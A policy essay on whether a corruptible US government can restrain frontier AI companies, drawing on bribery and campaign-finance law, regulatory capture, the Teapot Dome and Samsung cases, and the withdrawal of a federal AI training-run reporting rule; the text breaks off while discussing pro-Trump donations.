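# Can the US government be relied on to check frontier AI companies if officials can be bought?

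## The two positions and the terms they depend on

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Congress has created no single regulator for these companies, so older institutions share the power to restrain them: federal departments and commissions, Congress itself, the courts, the fifty states and, at elections, the voters. Any of these can act as a check, meaning a body with both the power and the will to stop, punish or expose what a company does. People disagree about whether these institutions would act against a very rich company whose products the government wants, and much of the disagreement concerns corruption.

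The sceptical position is that the US government is too corrupt for the job. As an argument it has three premises:

1. Frontier AI companies have enough money, and enough strategic value to the state, to buy favour from officials or bargain for it.
2. Some of the officials with power over these companies will sell the use of that power, or have private stakes in how they use it.
3. Nobody else would correct those officials in time.

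If all three hold, the likely result is accommodation, in which the government chooses not to restrain a company because of what the company gives it, what the company knows, or how valuable the company is to it.

The argument depends less on bribery than its tone suggests. A company's strategic value can influence honest officials too. A defence official may go easy on a company because the armed forces depend on its models, giving it the same leniency that a bribe would have bought. Private stakes need not involve a crime either. An official whose family holds shares in a chip maker has a conflict of interest, meaning a private stake in a decision he or she makes, whether or not the stake changes the decision.

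The case against relying on the government depends mostly on the claim that nobody would correct bought officials in time. Every government employs some people who would take money. Washington did in 1911, and the Supreme Court still upheld the break-up of Standard Oil that year. It matters more how quickly someone else notices a bought decision and reverses it, and how quickly they need to act depends on the harm. A court that voids an improper tax ruling after three years repairs most of the damage. But if a bought decision let a company publish a dangerous model, reversing it three years later would be useless, because nobody can recall the copies that strangers have downloaded.

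Defenders of government reply mainly that it is many bodies with rival interests. A company that has won over the White House still faces senators who want the president's job, state attorneys general from the other party and judges with life tenure. A statute that one official declines to use also remains available to the next. Officials answer to voters, and they quarrel with companies as readily as they court them. Sometimes they retaliate, using government power to punish a company for its speech or its refusals. Retaliation is a poor check, but it is hardly a sign that the company has bought the government. The proposed private substitutes (contracts, insurance, an auditor's right of access) mostly need a court to enforce them, so giving up on government would mean giving up much of these too.

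Campaign finance law has a small example of a legal power that survived after officials no longer wanted to use it. Before the Supreme Court of the United States decided *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026), the executive branch had concluded that certain spending limits were unconstitutional. The justices presumed that the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces those limits, would stop doing so. The limits still had some force, because the statute lets private parties sue when the FEC fails to act. But sceptics can also cite this case, because the Court struck down the limits, and one of the plaintiffs challenging them was JD Vance, who was by then vice president.

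"Government cannot be relied on alone" and "government cannot be discounted" are compatible conclusions, because a safeguard can be insufficient by itself and still reduce the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a given check has a 60 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous decision in time. A 40 per cent chance of failure is too high to accept when the result could be a catastrophe. But if checks of the same quality fail independently, adding a second lowers the chance that both fail to 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), and adding a third lowers the chance that all three fail to about 6 per cent. If one president appoints and can dismiss the heads of two departments, their checks may not be independent, because whatever wins over the president may disable both. The second department then adds little. So it helps to ask of any pair of checks whether the same gift, threat or argument would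 disable both.

### What US law counts as bribery

In American law, bribery means giving an official something of value in exchange for an official act, and prosecutors must prove that exchange, known as the quid pro quo. Much of what people call buying an official is therefore not bribery.

Section 201 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, defines bribery for federal officials. The giver commits the crime by corruptly giving, offering or promising anything of value with intent to influence an official act. The official commits it by corruptly demanding, accepting or agreeing to accept anything of value in return for being influenced. The payment can go to a relative or a company instead of the official. The maximum sentence is fifteen years in prison, the fine can reach three times the value of the bribe, and a court may bar the offender from federal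 office. The same section contains a lesser offence, the illegal gratuity, which is a payment to a federal official "for or because of" an official act, without an agreement to be influenced, and carries up to two years in prison.

Much depends on the meaning of "official act", which the Supreme Court narrowed in the case of Robert McDonnell, a governor of Virginia. Justia's *McDonnell v. United States* (2016) gives the facts in detail. Jonnie Williams, who ran a company marketing a tobacco-derived supplement, gave the governor and his wife more than $175,000 in loans and gifts, including a Rolex and $20,000 worth of designer clothes. He wanted Virginia's public universities to study the product. The governor arranged meetings, hosted a lunch at his official mansion and contacted other officials. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. McDonnell argued that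 he had set up such meetings "literally thousands of times" and expected his staff only to attend. The justices unanimously vacated the convictions.

Their test has two parts. Prosecutors must identify a specific matter that is pending before an official or could lawfully be brought before one, and it must be narrow enough to put on an agenda and check off when done. They must also show that the official decided or acted on that matter, or agreed to. Pressing another official to decide counts, as does advising another official while knowing that the decision will be based on the advice, but setting up a meeting, making a call or hosting an event is not enough by itself. Whether a state university would begin a study was specific enough, while "Virginia business and economic development" was too broad. By the same reasoning, an export licence for a named customer would qualify, but "American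 leadership in AI" would not. Evidence that an official took a company's money and was then only friendly to the AI industry therefore does not show that the official sold an official act.

Eight years later, the Court considered payments made after an official act, in a case about state and local officials only. The city of Portage, Indiana, bought five trash trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million while James Snyder was mayor, and the following year the dealer paid him $13,000. Snyder said the money was for consulting, but prosecutors called it a reward for the contracts, and a jury convicted him. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion, in OpenJurist's *Snyder v. United States* (2024), reversed the conviction. It held that the federal statute for state and local officials forbids a payment that the parties agree on before the act, even if the money arrives afterwards, but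 not a reward that nobody had promised.

In a dissent quoted by Salon (2024), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Congress had meant to punish rewards that officials corruptly accept in ways "functionally indistinguishable from taking a bribe". Salon overstated the ruling's effect when it said that local officials may now legally accept de facto bribes. Howe, in *Supreme Court limits scope of anti-bribery law*, reported the majority's point that states and cities already regulate gifts to their officials, and the gratuity offence for federal officials still stands. The ruling matters for AI, however, because states write and enforce their own AI laws. If a company thanks a state legislator with money it never promised beforehand, this federal statute no longer covers the payment, and whether it is allowed depends on how strict that state's rules are.

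Two hypothetical cases show what counts as bribery. In the first, an executive of an AI company approaches a Commerce Department official who is considering the company's application for an export licence. The executive says the company will pay $200,000 to a firm owned by the official's brother once the licence is granted, and the official agrees. Both have committed bribery because they agreed to exchange something of value for official action on a specific pending matter. This is true even though the money would go to the brother's firm and be paid later, and it would still be true if a superior refused the licence the next morning.

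In the other case, the founder of the same company gives $10 million of his own money to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The super PAC runs ads for a senator on the committee that handles AI bills, without consulting her campaign. She knows who paid, takes the founder's calls, and later votes against a bill he dislikes. All of this is lawful if they have no agreement, but it would be bribery if she had promised her vote in exchange for the money.

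TRAC's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, a running count of federal cases, shows only 43 prosecutions and 41 convictions under section 201 for fiscal year 2026 through June. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much they reflect honest officials, undetected deals or the narrow definition of bribery. A lack of convictions around AI companies is therefore weak evidence that money has had no effect on how officials treat them.

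The law treats conflict of interest separately from bribery. The U.S. Code (2011) lists bribery in section 201 and "acts affecting a personal financial interest" in section 208. An executive-branch official violates section 208 by taking part in a matter in which he or she has a financial interest, even if no one has given the official anything or made a deal. Section 208 does not cover the president, the vice president or members of Congress, and a president also has the immunity for official acts that the Supreme Court recognised in 2024.

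### Why election spending is mostly lawful

The senator and the founder stay within the law because of how the Supreme Court defines corruption in campaign finance cases. In the leading case, Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to show and advertise a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton close to the 2008 primaries, but federal law barred corporations from paying for that kind of election speech.

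Justia's *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) lays out the majority's reasoning, which is roughly that the First Amendment protects political speech whether the speaker is a person or a corporation, and that speakers need money to reach an audience. The majority accepted that the government may limit such spending to prevent corruption. But it held that independent expenditures, which are not coordinated with a candidate, do not give rise to corruption or its appearance, and that officials are not corrupt merely because a speaker has influence over or access to them. The Court therefore struck down the ban on independent spending by corporations but kept the ban on their giving directly to candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the same year, a federal appeals court in Washington applied this reasoning to committees that only spend independently, and super PACs followed.

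The weak point is the step from "no coordination" to "no corruption". In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens argued that corruption includes more than explicit bargains. He predicted that interest groups would get their way by threatening politicians with attack advertisements. Such a threat leaves little evidence, because the group doesn't have to buy the advertisement if the politician gives in.

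The Court has since moved further from Stevens. On 30 June 2026, in the case Vance and the Republican committees brought, it struck down limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that Congress may limit campaign money only to target quid pro quo corruption or its appearance, not to curb a donor's "undue influence" over an officeholder. Limits on gifts to candidates survive, as do public disclosure and the rules that count a gift to a party as a gift to the candidate if the donor earmarks it.

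Justice Elena Kagan thought those protections were too weak. In the dissent that Ballotpedia quotes, she said a donor can give a party up to half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills, compared with $7,000 to the candidate directly. She expected the old opportunities for exchanging money for official action to return.

Criminal law and campaign finance law therefore share one narrow idea of corruption. In most cases, a large donation from an AI executive is not a crime and does not prove that the recipient has sold anything. Whether such donations change policy is an empirical question that a ruling on what the Constitution permits cannot settle.

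### Regulatory capture

Sceptics are often concerned about regulatory capture, which is broader than bribery. It is regulation bent to serve the regulated industry, whether or not anyone commits a crime. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He treated regulation as something an industry demands and politicians supply. An industry can gain from the state's power to keep out new competitors, for example, and can offer votes and campaign money in return. The public loses, but each citizen loses so little that few think it worthwhile to resist.

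Ernesto Dal Bó, also an economist, distinguished two meanings of "capture" in a 2006 review of the research. In the broad sense, it is the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, from taxes to foreign policy. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad meaning suits AI better because many bodies share power over the companies and there is no single AI regulator.

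A prosecutor who alleges bribery has to prove an agreement about a particular act. Capture is harder to pin down because it means showing that a rule serves the industry at the public's expense, compared with some other rule officials could have adopted. Bribery may produce such a rule, but there are other causes that no law forbids. An agency without technical staff may learn what it knows about AI from the companies' engineers. An official may hope to work for one of the companies someday, or may spend so much time with their employees that the companies' view of the risks comes to seem like common sense.

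The charge is easy to make, so opponents of regulation can use it too. In a scholarly version, *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that when lawmakers write special statutes for new technologies, the largest firms will shape the rules because they are the best organised and have the most to gain. The resulting rules protect incumbents and hamper newcomers. He recommends passing few such statutes and relying on existing general law: tort suits for harm, contract law, and criminal penalties for fraud.

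The worry is reasonable, and a licensing regime that only the richest developers could afford would confirm it. But the risk that big companies might bend a law doesn't by itself justify passing none. A company may prefer no rule to any rule, in which case a captured legislature would serve it by failing to act. A lobbyist who warns of capture may be protecting the same interest as one who asks for regulation. A charge of capture therefore needs evidence about who wanted the particular proposal, who fought it, and who would gain from each realistic alternative, including doing nothing. Dickinson's remedy also depends heavily on government. Tort law restrains a company only if judges will hear the case and somebody will enforce the judgment, which puts him closer to the defenders of public institutions than his distrust of legislation might suggest.

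### Who can do what, and how to judge a case

Seven kinds of body matter most in the disputes between Washington and the AI companies.

| Body | What it can do to an AI company |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Write and enforce export controls, the federal rules on which chips, software or models may go to foreign countries and persons; grant or refuse licences |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand documents; sue over deceptive or unfair practices and unfair competition |
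| Justice Department | Prosecute the company, its executives or the officials it pays; bring antitrust suits |
| Congress | Pass laws, compel testimony, hold hearings, grant or withhold money |
| Courts | Order a company or an agency to stop; award damages; void unlawful government action |
| States | Pass their own AI laws; sue through their attorneys general |
| Voters | Remove elected officials and reward their rivals |

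These powers depend on one another, which affects how independently each can act. The president chooses the heads of Commerce and Justice and can dismiss them. Congress can overrule a president, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Courts can act only when someone with standing brings a case. States can act without federal permission until federal law overrides theirs, which is called preemption. Elections happen on fixed dates, and AI is rarely the only issue voters consider.

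A list of powers cannot show whether anyone will use them. For that, one has to look at what officials did when a company or an industry wanted something from them, and four questions make different episodes comparable:

1. Who held the power to restrain?
2. What did anyone give or offer them?
3. What did they do?
4. Who corrected them, and how fast?

The answers should be sorted by the strength of their evidence. A donation listed in a public filing is a fact, but the claim that it bought a decision may be only an inference from the order of events. An indictment is an allegation, and a conviction may be overturned.

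In McDonnell's case, the governor's own subordinates and the universities kept Williams from getting what he wanted, mostly by doing nothing. Most people remember the case differently. The universities and a state grant commission had the power to give Williams his studies, and the governor told him that he had little say in the matter. Nobody disputes that Williams handed over more than $175,000, but what the governor agreed to in return was always in dispute. Virginia's health secretary doubted the science and did not help. After the meeting the governor had asked for, one of the secretary's aides sent Williams what she later called a "polite blow-off" e-mail. At the governor's lunch in August 2011, Williams's company handed out eight $25,000 cheques for researchers to use in preparing grant proposals, but about six months later Williams was complaining that the universities did not return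 its calls. One university employee did include political pressure from the governor among the cons in a list of pros and cons. The indictment came only in January 2014, about two years after Williams's complaint, and by the summer of 2016 the convictions had been vacated.

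## Two proven bribery cases: Teapot Dome and Samsung

Robert McDonnell had little power to give his benefactor what he wanted, but Albert Fall, the US Secretary of the Interior from 1921 to 1923, had plenty. He gave leases to two oilmen, who each expected to make at least $100 million, and he took money from both. The affair, called Teapot Dome after one of the oil fields, is a useful test of whether anyone corrects a bought official in time, because a jury eventually convicted Fall of taking a bribe. In a South Korean case from the past decade, unlike in Fall's, the state thought it could not do without the company involved.

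### How Fall got control of the oil, and who paid him

Before the First World War, the US Navy began converting its ships from coal to oil, and presidents set aside three oil fields for it, including Elk Hills in California and Teapot Dome in Wyoming. In 1920 Congress put the Secretary of the Navy in charge of the fields. Interior Secretary Albert Fall began moving that power to his own department within a month of taking office, as Kobrick recounts in *United States v. Albert B. Fall* (2020), a history for the Federal Judicial Center. Naval officers objected, but Navy Secretary Edwin Denby told them that President Warren Harding already supported the transfer. The officers then proposed requiring the Navy's approval for any lease. Fall changed this to a requirement to consult the Navy, and Harding signed the order on 31 May 1921. When two officers later tried to block a small lease, Fall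 persuaded Denby to post one to South Carolina and the other to the Pacific.

The people closest to the decision failed to stop it, although several saw the danger. They all answered to Denby or Harding, so Fall needed only those two men on his side.

In November 1921 Fall discussed a large deal with Edward Doheny, an oilman he had known since their prospecting days in the 1880s, under which Doheny's company would build a fuel depot for the Navy at Pearl Harbor and receive drilling rights at Elk Hills. Two days later Fall telephoned to say he was ready for a loan they had talked about earlier. Doheny's son carried $100,000 in cash to Fall's apartment in a small black bag. Doheny also offered Fall a job at $50,000 a year once he left the cabinet. His company got the depot contract in April 1922 and a lease on the eastern half of Elk Hills that December.

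Harry Sinclair, the other oilman, negotiated the Teapot Dome lease in secret and without competing bidders. Fall signed it on 7 April 1922. The next month Sinclair gave Fall's son-in-law $198,000 in government bonds to pass on to Fall, and soon afterwards another $35,000 in bonds and $36,000 in cash.

### How the Senate found the money

Fall locked the Teapot Dome lease in his desk, but someone in his department told a conservationist lawyer about it, and the lawyer told the press. *The Wall Street Journal* reported it on its front page a week after Fall signed. By the end of April the Senate had voted 58 to 0 to investigate, but finding the payments took another 21 months.

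According to *Senate Investigates the Teapot Dome Scandal*, the Republicans who led the committee expected the inquiry to be tedious and probably futile, so they let its most junior Democrat, Thomas Walsh of Montana, run it. The Levin Center's *Thomas Walsh and the Teapot Dome Investigation* reports that someone ransacked the offices of Robert La Follette, the senator who had proposed the inquiry, and that Walsh believed his own phone was tapped. The hearings did not open until October 1923, and they produced nothing for the first month.

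Then a New Mexico newspaper publisher testified that Fall, who had once told him he was poor, was suddenly improving his ranch. Walsh produced records showing that Fall had paid years of overdue taxes in June 1922. Fall wrote to the committee that he had borrowed $100,000 from Edward McLean, the owner of *The Washington Post*, and had never received a cent from Doheny or Sinclair. Walsh travelled to Florida to question McLean, who admitted that Fall had returned his cheques uncashed. On 24 January 1924 Doheny told the committee that he had provided the $100,000. He called it a loan to an old friend and denied that it had influenced the contracts.

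Newspapers helped keep public attention on the affair. *The Denver Post* attacked the lease until its owners used the coverage to extract a $1 million settlement from Sinclair over another oilman's claim. The owners kept more than half of the money, and the hostile editorials then stopped. Walsh alleged that Sinclair had bought the paper's silence. That silence made little difference to the outcome because Sinclair had not bought off the other newspapers.

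### The power to compel testimony

The Senate also had to work around the attorney general, Harry Daugherty, who was a friend of both oilmen. In February 1924 his Justice Department had still not opened a criminal investigation. Congress took the oil cases away from him by directing President Calvin Coolidge, who had taken office when Harding died, to appoint special counsel. Coolidge chose a Democrat, Atlee Pomerene, and a Republican, Owen Roberts. A separate Senate committee investigated Daugherty, and Coolidge forced him out on 28 March. Days later a federal grand jury in Montana indicted Burton Wheeler, the senator who had demanded that investigation, for influence peddling. Wheeler called the charge Daugherty's revenge, and a jury acquitted him.

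The committee investigating Daugherty wanted records and testimony from his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. He ignored two subpoenas. The Senate ordered his arrest, and John McGrain, a deputy to its sergeant at arms, took him into custody in Cincinnati. A federal judge then freed him, ruling that the Senate had exceeded its powers.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but the opinion (reproduced by Justia) derives one from the power to legislate, because Congress needs information to legislate sensibly and the people who have it may not volunteer it. The justices also cited long practice, going back to a 1792 House inquiry that James Madison, one of the Constitution's framers, had voted for. They held that an inquiry is valid even if it might reveal a crime by an official.

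The power does not give Congress a general right to examine private affairs, and a witness may refuse questions that are not relevant to a proper inquiry. The case also concerned a private individual, so it helps Congress question a company's executives or an official's relatives but does not settle what Congress can demand from a president. The process was also slow, and Daugherty had been out of office for almost three years when the justices ruled. Two years later they upheld Sinclair's conviction for refusing to answer the Senate's questions. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center summarises that decision as holding that Congress could investigate his personal dealings with Fall.

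Forcing a witness to testify before Congress can make that witness harder to convict. Under an 1862 statute, if Congress compelled a witness to testify, prosecutors could not use the testimony against that witness in most criminal trials. Doheny had come to the Senate voluntarily, so the judge let jurors hear his admission at his conspiracy trial. Sinclair had testified under subpoena that he visited Fall's ranch to discuss leasing Teapot Dome, and the judge at his trial kept that statement from the jury.

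### The leases and the trials

The special counsel began by suing to cancel the leases in March 1924, seven weeks after Doheny's admission. Judges in Wyoming and California ordered the companies to stop drilling while the cases were pending. In May 1925 the California judge, Paul McCormick, voided the Elk Hills contracts. He held that the $100,000 invalidated them "regardless of whether it was a bribe, a gift, or a loan", so the government did not have to prove the exchange that a bribery conviction requires.

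The Wyoming judge upheld the Teapot Dome lease the following month. The government could not trace the bonds from Sinclair to Fall, because some witnesses had left the country and Fall's son-in-law refused to testify. An appeals court reversed the ruling, reasoning that judges in such a civil case may draw conclusions from silence. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against both companies. One ground was that Congress had never authorised leases of this kind, so the government could have recovered the oil fields even if nobody had found the money. Doheny's company did not get back what it had spent on the tanks at Pearl Harbor.

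The criminal cases went much worse for the government. A jury acquitted Fall and Doheny of conspiracy in 1926. Sinclair and Fall went on trial together the next year, but the judge declared a mistrial after prosecutors discovered that private detectives reporting to one of Sinclair's employees were following the jurors. At Sinclair's retrial, the jury acquitted him in under two hours. Republican senator Gerald Nye complained that "you can't convict a million dollars in the United States". One juror explained the verdict by saying that if Fall had been selling the lease, he would have asked for at least $2 million.

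In October 1929 another jury convicted Fall of taking a bribe from Doheny, and the judge sentenced him to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine. Five months later Doheny stood trial before the same judge for giving that bribe. The evidence was nearly the same, but the jury acquitted him in just over an hour. The two verdicts are legally compatible because each jury had to judge a different man's intent. Fall's false letter to the Senate suggested that he knew the payment was improper, but the judge excluded it from Doheny's trial because it did not show that Doheny knew this too.

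| Date | Event | Time since Doheny's payment |
|---|---|---|
| November 1921 | Doheny sends Fall $100,000 | – |
| April 1922 | Fall's department leases Teapot Dome and signs the Pearl Harbor contract with Doheny's company; newspapers report the Teapot Dome deal; the Senate orders an inquiry | 5 months |
| January 1924 | Doheny admits the payment | 2 years 2 months |
| March 1924 | Judges halt the drilling | 2 years 4 months |
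| February 1927 | The Supreme Court voids the Elk Hills lease | 5 years 3 months |
| October 1927 | The Supreme Court voids the Teapot Dome lease | 5 years 11 months |
| October 1929 | A jury convicts Fall | 7 years 11 months |
| March 1930 | A jury acquits Doheny | 8 years 4 months |
| July 1931 | Fall enters prison | 9 years 8 months |

Sinclair spent six and a half months in jail for contempt of Congress and contempt of court, not for bribery. He then went back to the oil business and died very rich. Voters did not punish the Republicans, the party in power, who won the 1924 and 1928 presidential elections by landslides. The leading candidate for the Democratic nomination in 1924 had done well-paid legal work for Doheny, which spoiled the Democrats' main argument against the Republicans. Congress tightened the reporting rules for campaign contributions in 1925, but the new law had no means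 of enforcement and achieved little.

### Samsung and the president's confidante

In 2015 Lee Jae-yong was taking over Samsung, South Korea's largest business group, from his ailing father. To secure control he needed a merger between two of its companies, Samsung C&T and Cheil Industries. An American hedge fund, Elliott Management, opposed the terms as unfair to C&T's shareholders. The National Pension Service, the state fund that invests South Koreans' pensions, was C&T's largest shareholder. It voted in favour, and the merger passed narrowly that July.

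Within weeks Samsung agreed to pay for horses and riding training for the daughter of Choi Soon-sil, a close friend of President Park Geun-hye. It also gave money to a winter sports centre linked to Choi's family. Korean courts eventually counted about 8.6 billion won (more than $7 million) of this as bribes. Lee denied seeking favours, and his lawyers argued that the president had pressured Samsung into paying.

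A court convicted a former health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, of abusing his power by pressing the pension fund to support the merger. The claim that Samsung's payments caused this interference is an inference. The vote came before the payments, and another court, which sentenced Lee in 2021, found that he had implicitly asked Park to help him succeed his father, a broader request than one vote.

Journalists exposed Choi's influence over the government in October 2016, and huge protests followed. In December the National Assembly impeached Park, with dozens of her own party's members voting against her. The Constitutional Court then removed her from office. Bangkok Post's *A look at Constitutional Court ruling on Park* reports that all eight judges agreed she had abused her office for Choi's benefit. According to The Hankyoreh's *Constitutional Court decides to oust Park* (2017), they rejected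 one of the other charges, holding that her responsibility over the sinking of the ferry Sewol was not a ground for removal. The court acted before any criminal court had convicted her, just as American judges had stopped the drilling years before a jury convicted Fall.

A court sentenced Lee to five years in prison in August 2017. An appeals court reduced and suspended the sentence the following February, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2019. Lee returned to prison in January 2021 with a sentence of two and a half years.

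| Date | Event | Time since the first payment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | The pension fund votes for the merger | 2 months before |
| September 2015 | Samsung begins paying | – |
| October 2016 | Journalists expose Choi's influence | 1 year 1 month |
| March 2017 | The Constitutional Court removes Park | 1 year 6 months |
| August 2017 | A court convicts Lee | 1 year 11 months |
| February 2018 | An appeals court frees him | 2 years 5 months |
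| January 2021 | A retrial returns him to prison | 5 years 4 months |
| August 2021 | The government paroles him | 5 years 11 months |
| August 2022 | The president pardons him | 6 years 11 months |

The government openly gave economic reasons for paroling Lee. The justice minister at the time cited the "national economic situation and the global economic environment", as DW's *Samsung's Lee Jae-yong to be released early on parole* (2021) reports. Business leaders and politicians had been calling for his release because of a worldwide chip shortage and Samsung's part in a vaccine deal with the United States. He had served 18 months in all. A year later a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, pardoned Lee, the chairman of the Lotte group and, by the count in The Korea Times' *Samsung heir Lee granted special presidential pardon* (2022), 1,691 others. Yoon's justice minister said the country needed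 such business leaders to overcome an economic crisis.

The Wire's *South Korean President Pardons Samsung Vice Chairman Jay Y Lee* called the pardon largely symbolic, since Lee was already free. But The Vibes' *Samsung boss gets presidential pardon from S. Korea* (2022) notes that the pardon lifted a five-year restriction on his employment.

This is a clear case of accommodation, and it can be explained without another bribe. Samsung Electronics' 2021 sales were nearly half the size of the national budget, on the figures in KED Global's *Samsung’s Lee reinstated; big moves in store for top conglomerate*, and two governments from rival parties treated its boss leniently. Yoon did so even though he had helped lead the investigation that first put Lee on trial. Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea pardons Samsung boss ‘to help the economy’* describes a long tradition of freeing convicted business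 leaders on economic grounds.

Politicians also received pardons. Park received hers at the end of 2021. A year later, Yoon pardoned Lee Myung-bak, an earlier president convicted of taking bribes from Samsung and other companies. JURIST's *South Korea president Yoon Suk Yeol pardons ex-president Lee Myung-bak* (2022) reports that Lee had served two years of a 17-year sentence and that the pardon cancelled 8.2 billion won in unpaid fines.

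### What each side can claim

Defenders of government can point out that wealth and powerful friends did not protect these deals from scrutiny. Fall had the president's approval and a friendly attorney general, and the Navy still recovered its oil. Park was the head of state, and she lost her job eighteen months after Samsung's first payment. In both countries, most of the people who acted against these officials did not owe them their positions. Even the two Constitutional Court judges Park had chosen voted with the others to remove her. Ask Korean's *The Impeachment Opinion, Annotated* (2017), written days after the ruling, presented Park's removal as a model for other democracies.

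Sceptics can reply that the officials suffered much more than the people who paid them. Fall went to prison for taking a bribe from Doheny, but another jury acquitted Doheny of giving it. Park lost the presidency and received a long prison sentence, while Lee served a year and a half and kept his company. A Seoul court refused to annul the merger in 2017, and in 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld Lee's acquittal on separate charges of manipulating share prices and accounts to bring it about.

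Cancelling a lease takes away the gain, but it does little to deter the next attempt unless the payer also risks a heavy fine or prison. Doheny paid $100,000 for contracts he thought would earn him a thousand times as much. If he had risked only that money, the payment would have been worth making even with a chance of success just above one in a thousand.

Most of the delay in both cases came before the public learned the facts. Of the 28 months between Doheny's payment and the orders to stop drilling, 26 passed before the payment became public. In South Korea, 13 of the 18 months before Park's removal passed before Choi's influence was exposed. After exposure, the first effective response took two months in the US and five in South Korea. Quicker disclosure would therefore have done more than quicker trials to stop the conduct sooner.

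These cases probably make government look more reliable than it is. Both are famous because investigators found the payments and courts confirmed them, and undiscovered bribes can't be included in the comparison. Removing a president is also harder in the United States, where it takes a two-thirds vote of a Senate that has never convicted one, whereas in South Korea a court decides after the assembly impeaches. Teapot Dome is a century old, and its oil companies were replaceable, since rival firms had wanted to bid for the same oil. Samsung is harder to replace and so closer to a frontier AI company, but Korea's practice of pardoning tycoons may not carry over to the United States.

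The harm in both cases was also slow. Oil companies need years to empty a field, so the judges who stopped the drilling in 1924 saved most of the reserve, and the Navy left it almost untouched until 1976. The Samsung merger took months to arrange. An AI company that had bought permission to release a dangerous model could publish it in an afternoon. Even a response as fast as the one to Doheny's admission, which took two months, would come long after the release. If a company bought permission to build a data centre or ship a large order of chips, it would need longer to use that permission, so a court would still have time to intervene.

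## A federal reporting rule withdrawn after AI industry donations

On 11 September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to tell the government before training the largest AI models. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department formally withdrew the proposal that December. In the meantime, people with large stakes in AI gave tens of millions of dollars to a committee that supports Trump. The Lever, an investigative news outlet, presented the donations alongside the rule's history in September 2026 and described them as "money in, regulations out", according to Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026).

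Unlike the payments Albert Fall hid, these donations appear in public filings. They appear lawful, and no prosecutor has alleged a bribe. The dispute is over whether the donations caused the rule's withdrawal.

### What the rule would have required

The rule was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information about "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose AI models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand reports from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. The new rule, published in the Federal Register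 as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have made such reports routine.

Training a model with more than 10^26 computational operations would have triggered a report. So would acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. A cluster at that limit would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at its maximum speed, and longer in practice, because real clusters run well below their maximum. The duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to anyone else located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them technology companies with ample resources.

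By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have had to e-mail BIS about any such training run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. A developer that decided in March to begin a very large training run in August would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions promptly, officials would have had the answers by early June, two months before the run began.

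The questions would have covered the company's training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the company protected them from theft. BIS also wanted the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. This included testing whether a model could make biological weapons easier to build, find exploitable holes in software or copy itself.

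The rule would have given officials early warning, but they would have needed some other power to stop a training run or a release. BIS would also have had to keep the reports confidential unless the president decided that secrecy was contrary to the national defence, so voters would have learned little from them.

Coverage of the withdrawal makes the rule sound stronger than that. Raw Story repeats The Lever's statement that officials thought the rule was necessary to prevent "dangerous accidents" that "could result in injury or even loss of life". Those words come from a passage about defence products that incorporate AI, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why the government needed to know whether the models were reliable. Other parts of the proposal address wider dangers, including the use of AI by hostile states and terrorists. When BIS announced the proposal,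 it called the information it would collect "vital" for ensuring that the technology was safe, could withstand cyberattacks and was hard to misuse.

### How the rule ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration. Three days later he signed another order, telling agencies to review what they had done under Biden's. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to demand reports, so the Commerce Department could in principle have finished the rule. But nobody above the department was asking for one any more, and Trump had made clear that he opposed the project.

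The reporting rule formally ended in December 2025, when it was listed as withdrawn in the Unified Agenda, the government's periodic list of regulations in preparation. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that the list groups finished and withdrawn rules together as "completed" actions. An agency can leave an abandoned proposal on such a list for months, so the December date is poor evidence of when the decision to withdraw the rule was made.

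### Who gave what, and when

Most of the money went to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, reports that MAGA Inc. raised about $200 million in the eight months after the 2024 election, almost all of it from donors of $1 million or more. That was over six times the previous record for such a period, which groups supporting Biden set in 2021.

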